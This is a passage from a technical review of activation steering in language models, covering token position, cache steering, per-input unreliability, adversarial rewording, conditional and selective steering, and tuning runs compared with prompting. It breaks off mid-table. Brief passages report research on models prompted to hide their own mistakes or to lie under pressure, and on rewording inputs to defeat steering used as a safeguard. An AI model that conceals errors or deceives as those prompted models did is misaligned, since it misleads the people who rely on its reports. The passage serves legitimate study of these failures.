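Steering only at the start has limits when the target is grammar. Klerings and colleagues first steered tense at every generated token. When asked for a random sentence, Llama 3.1 8B used the target tense without degenerating in 94 per cent of cases, and Qwen2.5 7B in 96 per cent. But the content often changed too. For example, steering Llama towards the present tense replaced a sentence about a sunset with one about a 25-year-old vegetarian.

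They then varied the position in a task where the model had to repeat a sentence. The table shows what Llama wrote for the sentence "It is snowing." when they steered it towards the past tense.

| Tokens steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Last token at every generation step | It was a day |
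| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |

The hidden state at one token determines the next token, which explains most of this pattern. Steering at "It" changes the choice between "is" and "was". Steering at "is" comes too late, because the model has already written the verb. Steering at every step produces "was", but the vector keeps acting after the model has chosen the verb, and the sentence loses its subject.

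In a second task, where the model had to change the tense of a sentence, steering the prompt did not work at all, but steering during generation did. Klerings and colleagues suggest that repetition relies on copying a pattern in the prompt, so changing the pattern changes the copy. They looked at only three examples per task and two tenses, so their results show that position can matter but not how often it does.

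Steering the last prompt token had no effect here, although Prefix Steering succeeded. This may be because the behaviours differ. An instruction about format or tone applies to the whole answer, and the model can keep reading it from the cache. In a copying task, the model chooses the verb's tense at a single point, and the sentence in the prompt favours a different tense, so the edit has to come directly before that choice.

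Some behaviours offer such moments again and again. In Vitenko's experiments, a reasoning model decides at each paragraph break whether to check its work, and the program steers only there. The starting point hardly mattered. On 200 development questions, Vitenko began steering immediately or after 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens:

| Start of steering | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
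|---|---|---|
| First paragraph break | 48.6% | −4.0 |
| After 256 tokens | 51.5% | +2.5 |
| After 512 tokens | 46.9% | −1.0 |
| After 1,024 tokens | 44.2% | +1.5 |

All four changes in accuracy are within the margin of error.

To choose when to steer, Vitenko trained a probe to predict at each break whether the coming check would correct a mistake. The probe ranked useful checks above other cases 84 per cent of the time. Vitenko then left the model unsteered whenever the probe predicted a useful check. On 400 hard questions, this was no more accurate than leaving the same share of breaks unsteered at random, and it saved 20 per cent of tokens instead of 30. This may be because steering changes the model's later states, so a probe trained on unsteered text predicts less accurately.

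### Editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues go further and leave the hidden states alone. Their method, cache steering, lets the model read the prompt normally and then edits the stored keys and values of one token, at every layer:

K ← K + c_k S_k

V ← V + c_v S_v

S_k and S_v are differences in means, computed from keys and values instead of hidden states. The two strengths, c_k and c_v, are the same at every layer. Since the model never processes the stored entries again, an edit at layer 5 does not change the entry at layer 6. A user therefore doesn't have to choose a layer, and edits at different layers can't add up within the edited token. They can still combine in new tokens that attend to the cache, because each new token passes through all the edited layers.

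Belitsky and colleagues wanted to make small models reason step by step. They used pairs of prompts containing the same worked examples, one with the reasoning and the other with only the final answers. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of these prompts, then edited the keys and values at the last token of new prompts. By the time these are in the cache, the model has already used that token to predict the next one, so they added a neutral token, such as a line break, that attends to the edited entry before the answer begins.

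In the tuned settings, c_k was almost always zero, so the method mostly changes the information later tokens get from the edited position and rarely changes how much they attend to it.

The comparison covered six models and four tests, with a difference-in-means vector added at every generated token. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks. The figures selected here are percentages of correct answers and exclude the fourth test, CommonsenseQA.

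| Model and test | No steering | Every token | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 74.3 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 80.0 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 65.3 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| Phi-4-mini, PIQA | 78.3 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 23.8 | 18.0 |

Cache steering scored higher than continuous steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and averaged about one point higher across all 24. Its advantage was weakest on GSM8K, where each method scored higher on three models. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that models already reason step by step on this well-known test, so cache steering has little to add. But continuous steering raised Qwen2 0.5B's GSM8K score by six points, so that model did have room to improve.

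These results come from always choosing the most likely token. With random sampling instead, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 14 of the 24 combinations. It helped fairly reliably on ARC-Challenge and PIQA, but in only one of six models on GSM8K.

### Is cache steering easier to tune?

Belitsky and colleagues did not tune the two methods equally. For continuous steering, they tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 3 at three to seven middle layers, which makes nine settings for four of the six models. They always built the vector from 200 pairs with five worked examples each. For cache steering, they tuned the number of pairs, the number of examples and the two strengths separately for each model and test. This difference alone could explain an average lead of one point.

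The tuned strength, c_v, also varied between tests, from 1 to 3 on GSM8K and from 4 to 10 on the others. A setting tuned for one kind of question could therefore be off by a large factor on another.

To show that the method is stable, Belitsky and colleagues varied its settings for Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Challenge. The unsteered model scores 53.7 per cent. Accuracy peaked at 55.0 per cent with a steering strength of c_v = 6 and fell below 52 per cent beyond 8, so raising the strength by a little more than a third turned a small gain into a small loss. The decline was gradual, but the range of strengths that helped was not very wide.

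The test of continuous steering used a smaller set of questions, five layers and the same three strengths, which differ by factors of two and three. The cache test used smaller steps between strengths and had no layer to vary. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both methods, express each strength as a multiple of that method's best strength, and measure text quality as well as accuracy.

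Cache steering can also be too strong. In another experiment, Belitsky and colleagues used it to steer a 360-million-parameter model towards five reasoning styles, without tuning the strength for each. Three styles appeared in at least 90 per cent of answers. For a fourth, in which the model should state a strategy and then carry it out, half of the answers repeated "Strategy:" in a loop, which the researchers attribute to oversteering. A single edit therefore caused the kind of failure that, under the compounding explanation, comes from repeated edits.

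Cache steering has a clearer advantage in speed. On an H100 GPU generating one answer at a time, the unsteered model and cache steering both took about 10 milliseconds per token, while continuous steering took about 15. The gap widened when the program generated 16 answers at once. Adding a few thousand numbers is a tiny part of a language model's work, so most of the extra time probably comes from the software that interrupts the model at each step, and a more efficient implementation could reduce it. The time per answer also depends on length, and cache steering made Llama 3.2 3B write 285 tokens on average instead of 160, because its answers included more reasoning.

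## Why one setting does not suit every input

Users normally choose a layer, a strength and a set of tokens based on the average result over some test prompts. That average can improve even if steering does nothing on some prompts and moves others the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by 3 on six prompts and lowers them by 1 on four. The average gain is 1.4, but the wanted answer has become less likely on 40 per cent of the prompts. Raising α would not help those four, because it tends to strengthen both effects.

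### How many inputs move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affected individual questions in 40 multiple-choice data sets, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they calculated the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at each strength, and fitted a straight line to these differences. The line slopes upward when steering works as intended. In several data sets, it sloped downward for almost half of the questions, which means that steering had the opposite effect on them.

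The answer format explains some of this variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, as well as "Yes" and "No", across the training examples, but the models were still easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular letter or word. The easier letter was "B" for a data set on corrigibility and "A" for one on self-awareness. These format effects explained much of the variation between questions in some data sets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

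In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 data sets from the same collection and seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven raised the average log-odds of the wanted answer. But steering lowered those log-odds for about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3 per cent in the best data set to 50 per cent in the worst. The prompt type made little difference, even though two vectors for the same behaviour could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07.

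A third is a large share, but it includes every backward movement, however small. A question whose log-odds fall from 3.0 to 2.9 counts, although the model still gives the wanted answer with about 95 per cent probability. A vector with no consistent effect would be expected to produce a share of 50 per cent, so in the worst data sets the vector may have captured nothing useful, rather than working in reverse on half the inputs.

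Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not already show.

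### Warning signs in the training examples

Two measurements of the training examples predict which data sets will respond reliably to steering. One is how well the pairs agree on a direction. Each pair gives a difference, the state with the behaviour minus the state without it, and the measurement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the differences were (1, 6) and (5, 2), and the steering vector was their average, (3, 4). Their cosine similarities with the vector are 0.89 and 0.85, so both point in roughly the same direction as it does. If the differences had been (9, −2) and (−3, 10), their average would also have been (3, 4), but the similarities would have been only 0.41 and 0.59. The same vector would then be a compromise between two quite different changes.

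The other measurement is the discriminability index d′, which is also used to rank layers. In Braun's fuller analysis of the 36 data sets, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger average effects and fewer shifts opposite to the intended direction. Vectors for the more reliable data sets also needed fewer examples to reach a stable direction. A user can therefore get a rough warning of unreliable steering by building vectors from several small subsets of the examples and checking whether they point the same way.

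These measurements describe a whole data set, so a user can't predict from them which prompts will fail. The evidence for them also comes from one layer of one model, since Braun's thesis and the 2025 paper use the same set-up. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study by Bas and Novak (2025) found a less consistent link between separation and steering success.

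### Rewording a question until steering fails

Users may phrase the same question in many ways, and Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested how much this can matter. They used six persona data sets with yes-or-no questions, five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and four steering methods:

- difference in means
- principal component analysis
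- Inference-Time Intervention
- ODESteer, which learns a push that depends on the input

Three programs reworded the test questions by replacing words with synonyms, altering characters, or masking words and letting another language model fill the gaps. Each program searched for a version that made the steered model less likely to give the wanted answer, and used an automatic score to check that the meaning stayed close to the original. It stopped once the probability of the wanted answer fell below 0.3.

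Le and Le use two main measures, which compare the model with and without steering on the same question. *Directional robustness* is the share of questions on which steering still raises the log-odds of the wanted answer. *Strength reduction* is the share on which the gain is smaller than for the original wording. They include only questions where the steered model originally gave the wanted answer a probability above 0.3. The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B on the self-improvement persona, in per cent.

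| Method | Steering helps, original wording | Steering helps, reworded | Gain is smaller after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 81 | 33 | 94 |
| Principal component analysis | 74 | 10 | 85 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| ODESteer | 55 | 22 | 75 |

The paper's headline figure of 64 percentage points is the fall from 74 to 10. No method was consistently robust, not even ODESteer, which adapts to the input. Inference-Time Intervention looks stable in this table only because it helped on at most half of the original questions.

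This result is a worst case because the search looks for inputs that defeat the steering. The study doesn't show how often ordinary typing errors and paraphrases would do so. The result is more relevant to someone who wants to use steering as a safeguard against hostile users, although the search requires access to the steered model's probabilities.

A third result, the fall in the probability of the wanted answer, is harder to interpret. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average probability for the conscientiousness persona was 0.94 both without steering and with a vector from principal component analysis. After rewording, it was 0.14. Steering had made no difference before the rewording, so the rewording must mainly have changed the model's own answer. Strength reduction also has to be compared with a baseline. If rewording changed the gain at random, the gain would shrink about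 half of the time, so the 50 per cent found for the same model on the religion persona is no evidence of weaker steering, although the 94 per cent in the table is.

Rewording the training examples also affected the choice of layer. With difference-in-means vectors in Qwen3 14B, LayerNavigator's top-ranked layer was one or two layers from the best layer on clean data, but 9 to 17 layers away on reworded data. Building vectors from reworded examples restored some of the steering effect on reworded questions, mostly in the medium-sized and larger models, and usually with little loss on the original questions.

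### Why the same push can help one input and hinder another

Gao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the variation. Picture the hidden state for one prompt as a point, and mark a second point where the model would write a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The line from the first point to the second is the ideal push for this prompt. Gao and colleagues call it the axis. A steering vector averaged over many other prompts rarely points exactly along it, so the vector has one part along the axis and another part sideways:

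v = v_axis + v_sideways + a remainder with little effect

Changing one concept without affecting the others would require their directions to be perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, and a model may represent far more concepts than that. If it does, some directions must overlap, so a push toward the target concept also contains a mixture of others. The push makes the target concept appear sooner when that concept dominates the mixture, but delays or suppresses it when other concepts dominate.

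Suppose a vector for formal language also pushes the model slightly towards long sentences. This push may help the formal tone emerge when a prompt asks for a cover letter, but interfere with it when a prompt asks for a four-word text message. The vector is the same, but each prompt has its own axis and mixture of concepts.

The possible sideways directions form a circle around the axis, and some sectors of the circle help steering while others hinder it. Repeating the circle along the axis gives a cylinder, which gives the *cylindrical representation hypothesis* its name. The hypothesis keeps the assumption that each concept has a fixed linear direction but drops the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular.

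Under this hypothesis, once the axis for a prompt is known, one can calculate the size of the sideways push but not which sectors help. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (3, 4) could be three units of the first concept plus four of the second, or five units of the third alone. Two prompts can therefore have the same axis for different reasons, and the same sideways push can help one and hinder the other.

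Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each test prompt, they estimated the axis by comparing the prompt with a version that asks for the concept. They then shrank the sideways part of the steering vector in 25 steps, trying 25 strengths at each step. In the Gemma results they highlight, shrinking the sideways part meant that, on average, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths.

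Another test checked whether prompts with similar axes start to show the concept at similar strengths. The correlation was −0.03, which is practically zero. The hypothesis predicts this result, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the estimated axis might be inaccurate, or the strength at which a judge first notices the concept might vary for unrelated reasons.

### Would better vectors remove the variation?

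A competing view is that poor vectors cause most of the variation. If the training examples mix the behaviour with answer letters, wording or topic, the vector will work only where those features happen to help. Cleaner examples should then make the vector reliable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* takes a similar position, attributing much of the gap between its own strong results and weaker ones in other studies to more specific training data and a careful choice of layer.

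The multiple-choice results partly support both views. Tan and colleagues found format effects, which means something other than the behaviour influences the outcome, and low agreement between pairs suggests that the vector mixes several changes. But the format effects persisted in balanced data, and vectors from seven kinds of training prompt were about equally reliable. Better data may still help, though changing the prompt format was not enough.

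A direct test would steer the same inputs with many different vectors. If vectors built from better training data no longer shifted any inputs opposite to the intended direction, poor vector quality would be the main cause of those shifts. If each new vector failed on a different set of inputs, but vectors built for each individual input worked, the limitation would be using a single direction for every input.

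One could also keep the push along an input's axis fixed and rotate only the sideways part. The cylindrical hypothesis predicts that some rotations help and others hinder, and that the helpful ones differ between inputs. If the sideways part were only noise, its direction should matter little. Gao and colleagues did a version of this for individual prompts and found sectors that stayed in roughly the same place along the axis. However, they took the axis and the plane from vectors they had optimized for that same prompt. A stronger test would be to use ordinary steering vectors and predict which new prompts will fail.

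The two explanations could both be true. A cleaner vector could reduce the average sideways push, and the push that remains could still suit some prompts better than others.

### Checking an answer after steering

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's hidden state whether steering worked on a particular input, but only after the model has answered. Hundia and colleagues ran the finished answer through the unsteered model and projected the resulting hidden state onto the steering direction. They predicted that the answer showed the behaviour if the projection lay on the same side of the midpoint as the training examples with that behaviour.

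The predictions were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination in all three models. For survival instinct and sycophancy, it was between −0.07 and 0.30. The check worked for the three behaviours with a high d′, meaning those whose training examples were well separated.

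In open-ended text, the results varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. No single token determines whether a long answer shows the behaviour, and averaging over the response may obscure the parts that matter. The method could replace a judge for some multiple-choice tests, but it isn't reliable enough to decide which free-text answers to keep.

### Steering only when it is needed

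Several newer methods adjust the steering to each input as the model runs. Most vary when or how strongly they steer the model but keep the direction fixed. These methods can avoid steering inputs that don't need it, but they can't correct a direction that is wrong for a particular input.

The simplest way to adapt steering to the input is to turn it on or off. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CAST, which compares the hidden state with a direction that represents a condition, such as harmful content. CAST steers the model only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold τ. It steers harmless inputs if τ is too low and misses inputs that need steering if τ is too high.

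Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text, using as few as 32 examples of each. Its output g(h) lies between 0 and 1 and scales the edit for each token. With plain addition, this becomes

h ← h + g(h) αv, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

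Here w and b are the weights and bias of the regression. If α = 2, a token with g = 0.9 gets a push of 1.8v, and one with g = 0.05 gets 0.1v. The detector can also scale other kinds of edits.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods for making text less toxic. For each method, they reported the lowest toxicity score (in per cent) it reached without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5 per cent or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3 per cent.

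| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference in means, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Difference in means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS improved on constant steering in all three models. CAST did so in the two Qwen models but did much worse in Gemma. These CAST scores come from the team that developed DSAS, so they may understate how well CAST can work.

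Another experiment steered a model away from mentioning bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model with constant steering switched to programming code, while the model with DSAS continued the story. For a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, DSAS suppressed mentions of bananas, but some continuations were barely coherent. A detector can prevent unnecessary steering, but the edit can still make text less coherent where the detector turns it on.

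With DSAS, the user still has to tune α and also has to collect neutral examples. An optional threshold skips layers where the detector is inaccurate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set it to 0 for toxicity and 0.75 for bananas, so this setting did not carry over between tasks either. If the detector is uninformative, its output stays near 0.5, and DSAS behaves much like constant steering at half strength.

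### Moving a state only as far as needed

Constant addition also ignores how much of the behaviour an input already shows. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* instead measures each token's component along a unit direction u and compares it with a boundary m. The method leaves tokens above the boundary alone. For those below it, the paper proposes two rules:

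target: h ← h + (s − h·u)u

mirror: h ← h + 2α(m − h·u)u

The target s is the average component of the examples with the behaviour, plus α times the standard deviation of those components. With α = 1, the mirror rule moves a token as far above the boundary as it was below it.

Capping is a similar method that moves a state back only to the edge of its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) uses it along a direction that measures how far a model is acting as its usual assistant persona. Capping has no strength setting to tune, but the user has to decide where the normal range ends.

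In the two-dimensional example, the groups had average components of 2.8 and 7.8, so we set the boundary halfway between them, at 5.3. The table compares where each rule moves three states.

| Rule | Component 4.0 | Component 5.2 | Component 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 1 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Target at 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Mirror, α = 1 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Cap with a floor of 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

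The state at 5.2 lies just below the boundary. The target rule moves it by 2.6, while the mirror rule moves it by only 0.2. This difference probably explains why the mirror rule harmed general ability less when the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty, since much ordinary text in that model falls near or below the boundary.

In the main honesty test, a system prompt told the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Constant addition and both selective rules restored much of the model's honesty, scoring between about 62 and 77 out of 100 with similar coherence. But constant addition made the model repeat itself more in long conversations and performed much worse after a small change of layer or strength. The selective rules worked over a wider range of settings.

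The selective rules also worked on tasks unlike the training examples. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, the honesty score rose from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent with the target rule and to 75.5 with the mirror rule. In a version of Among Us, a game in which some players must deceive the rest, the researchers steered only the deceivers towards honesty. This raised the other players' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 with the target rule and to 80 with the mirror rule. The paper's main results for these two tests don't include constant addition, so they show that the honesty direction transfers but not how much the selective rules contribute.

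### Rejecting edits that make the output implausible

Instead of examining the hidden state, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, check what the edit does to the next token. Their method, DIRECTER, makes a model pay more attention to its instructions. It adds no steering vector. At each step it multiplies the cached keys of the instruction tokens by 100, and then compares the steered prediction with the unsteered one. It accepts the edit only if

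p(steered favourite) ≥ β · p(unsteered favourite)

Both probabilities come from the unsteered model, and β is 0.5. Suppose the unsteered model gives "The" a probability of 0.40, "Dear" 0.25 and "Banana" 0.01. The minimum is half of 0.40, or 0.20, so the program accepts an edit that makes "Dear" the most likely token and rejects one that makes "Banana" the most likely. After a rejection, it tries again with half as many layers, keeping those where the edit has the most influence. If no version passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

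Across three sets of instruction-following tests, DIRECTER raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 70.0 to 76.5. One test asked for solutions to word problems in a prescribed format. PASTA, an older method that makes a fixed edit to attention, followed the format in 98.9 per cent of cases, but the share of correct solutions fell from 82.7 to 62.7 per cent. DIRECTER scored 99.1 per cent on format and 86.9 per cent on correctness. It also did better than steering any fixed number of layers, which suggests that the right strength changes during an answer as well as between prompts. The extra checks slowed generation by about 16 per cent.

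The new threshold β does not seem to need very careful tuning. The best value was around 0.5, but every value Kang and Kim tried beat no steering on their main instruction-following test. They also added the check to PASTA and a second attention method, and it removed much of the damage that both methods caused at their recommended settings. They did not test the check with difference-in-means vectors.

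With β = 0.5, the rule prevents such a vector from changing the most likely token whenever the unsteered model gives that token a probability above two thirds, because every other token then has less than half as much. This suits instructions that the model already partly follows. It would work poorly for steering a model away from something it is confident about, such as a popular misconception, because the rule would block the necessary edits.

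## A full tuning run, and when prompting does better

The best choices of layer, strength and which tokens to steer depend on one another, so users have to search for them together. A search can take more than a hundred runs and still end with a setting that works less well than one sentence in the prompt. The procedure below combines steps from several published searches and starts with the tests that take the least compute, so that users can stop early if steering is unlikely to work.

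### The search, step by step

1. Set a limit on damage before looking at any steered text. For example, require at least 29 of 32 answers to be fluent, and allow a loss of at most two points on an ability the model will need. If the unsteered model already fails, stop, because steering is unlikely to repair it.
2. Split the examples into one set for building the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. If there are too few to detect a gain that would matter, collect more before going on.
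3. Score the unsteered model and a carefully written prompt. If the prompt does the job, stop, unless there is a separate reason to want a vector.
4. Build a vector at each candidate layer and shortlist the three layers with the highest d′. If the examples barely separate at any layer, or if vectors from two halves of the data point in clearly different directions, go back and rebuild the vector.
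5. Start with a short span, such as the last prompt token and the first few tokens of the answer, as Zhu and Zhu do. Steer every generated token only if the short span is too weak at every usable strength.
6. At each shortlisted layer, raise the strength until the text breaks, then try about five values below that point. If the text breaks at all three layers before the behaviour appears, abandon this vector.
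7. Replace the vector with a random one of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. If the behaviour score changes about as much, stop, because the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the chosen direction.
8. Run the winning setting once on the test set, with open-ended questions and reworded versions of the prompts. If the gain disappears there, or the prompt from step 3 does better, don't use the vector.

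A user who adjusts α after seeing the test result has used the test set for tuning, and needs new prompts to test the new value.

Rebuilding the vector can help more than a finer search. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) keeps the edit fixed and changes only the text and token positions that supply the hidden states used to build the vector. This substantially changed how often steering succeeded across three models and four kinds of task. The best states came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. The presence of the behaviour in the source text did not by itself explain success.

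The tuning set can be fairly small. *PIVOT* (2026), which steers models that act as tutors, repeats its strength sweep on fewer examples and finds the same rise and fall in the intended teaching moves and the same sharp drop in fluency at high strengths.

A run means generating and scoring an answer to every tuning prompt at one setting. With 32 prompts, the full grid that Hundia and colleagues used takes 110 runs (3,520 answers), and their three-layer shortlist takes 15 (480 answers). Trying both a short span and continuous steering doubles the 15 runs to 30. Testing the unsteered model, prompting and a random vector adds one run each, for a total of 33. A few short trials are also needed to find the strength at which the text breaks down.

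### The Eiffel Tower Llama

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) documents a search of this kind from start to finish. Louapre wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The steering vector came from a published sparse autoencoder. Louapre chose layer 15 of 32 because features in the middle layers tend to represent abstract concepts, and found one feature there that clearly represented the Eiffel Tower.

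The strength that worked differed between two prompts. In reply to "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Anthropic had reported using strengths of 5 to 10 times a feature's highest natural activation. For this feature that would mean about 25 to 50, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish, and Louapre could not explain the difference.

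For a systematic search, Louapre used AlpacaEval, a collection of about 800 everyday instructions, and set aside half of it for the final test. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. Three cheaper measures supplemented the judge:

- how improbable the answer was to the unsteered model
- what share of its three-token sequences were repeats
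- whether it contained the word "Eiffel"

The steering vector had length 1, so α was the length of the vector added to the hidden state. In this model, the typical length of a hidden state roughly equals the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. Louapre therefore swept α from 0 to about 14, with 50 prompts at each value.

| Strength | Share of the typical state's length | What the model wrote |
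|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Less than a third | Ordinary answers |
| 5 to 10 | One third to two thirds | References to the tower, with an abrupt loss of quality |
| Above 10 | More than two thirds | Fewer references, and eventually the letter E over and over |

Most of the change happened between strengths of 7 and 9, and the best value was 8.5, or 57 per cent of the typical length of a state. Adding a perpendicular vector of that size turns a state by about 30 degrees. A search that doubled the strength at each step, trying 4, 8 and 16, would have tested only one value in the useful range.

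The curve was very noisy even with 50 prompts per value, so 8.5 is only an approximate optimum. Louapre gives a formula for the smallest significant difference between two groups of answers, which is 0.14 standard deviations with 400 answers per group and 0.39 with 50. A small tuning set is therefore enough to find the useful range of strengths, but not to reliably rank neighbouring strengths within it.

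In the final test on 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score, the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, averaged only 0.44 because a single zero rating makes an answer's overall score zero. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1 overall, so at least 56 per cent of the steered answers must have had a zero on at least one rating. The unsteered model, with a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every answer, averaged 1.67 overall.

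### What improved the Eiffel Tower model

Louapre then tried three changes, the first of which was to clamp the feature at a fixed value instead of adding the vector. At the same strength, clamping increased references to the tower without worsening the other ratings. It may help because addition overshoots when the feature is already active, or because clamping overrides any later suppression of the topic. Louapre tested neither explanation.

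The second change was to the decoding. Louapre lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes sampling favour likely tokens more, and added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already written. Repetition fell and fluency improved, with no loss of references to the tower. Changing the sampling settings may therefore fix some of the damage that users attribute to a bad α. The test doesn't show which setting helped, because both changed together, and a penalty can hide repetition without restoring the sense of the text.

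The third change was to steer more features, and it helped least. Louapre found 19 features for the tower across seven layers and selected eight from layers 11 to 23. Trying five strengths for each feature would mean testing 390,625 combinations, so Louapre used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to pick the next setting. Steering two or eight features gave slightly better fluency and instruction-following but slightly fewer references to the tower, and the combined score barely rose. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy.

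The repetition score had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction-following, so a user can screen out most broken settings by counting repeats before using a judge. Searching for the word "Eiffel" was less informative, as its results had a correlation of 0.45 with the judge's rating of the concept.

This run covered one concept in one small model. The system prompt worked far better than any steered version, so anyone who only wanted references to the Eiffel Tower didn't need steering.

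### AxBench

A much larger comparison found a similar result. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether different methods can make a model work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. They used 500 concepts for each of four test sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For every concept, the model answered ten AlpacaEval instructions at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it.

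A judge model gave the same three ratings that Louapre later adopted, and the score is again their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean ranks an awkward but usable steered answer with three ratings of 1 above an unsteered answer with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, while an ordinary average would rank the unsteered answer higher.

The table shows averages over the four sites. Detection is the probability that a method assigns a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

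| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the hidden states | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA, small trained additions to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
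| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means detected concepts best, but its steering score was about a quarter of the score for prompting. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well but hardly steered. By the same calculation as before, at least 76 per cent of the answers steered with difference in means must have received a zero on one of the ratings.

Prompting scored much higher in the larger model, rising from about 0.71 to 1.07, while difference in means scored 0.24 in both models. The difference-in-means score also depended heavily on the layer, and in the 9B model it was 0.322 at layer 20 but 0.158 at layer 31. Wu, Arora and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, so a proper search might have found a better one, but that layer would have needed more than three times the layer 20 score to match prompting.

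The training examples may also have disadvantaged difference in means. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote those without it, in response to different instructions. Subtracting one average from the other therefore gives a vector that also includes some of the difference between the two models' writing styles. Pairs that differ only in the concept would probably give a cleaner vector.

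### Later entries that narrowed the gap

The gap narrowed mainly through better training of the vector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the program adds the vector, and less likely when the program removes the component along the vector. RePS also varies the strength during training so that the vector works at more than one strength.

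In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used training to set the strength as well. Their method edits only four tokens of the prompt, two at the beginning and two at the end in the variant they recommend. The table gives AxBench scores for three models, and both kinds of trained vector use RePS training.

| Model and layer | Prompt | Difference in means | RePS, every token | Trained strength, four prompt tokens |
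|---|---|---|---|---|
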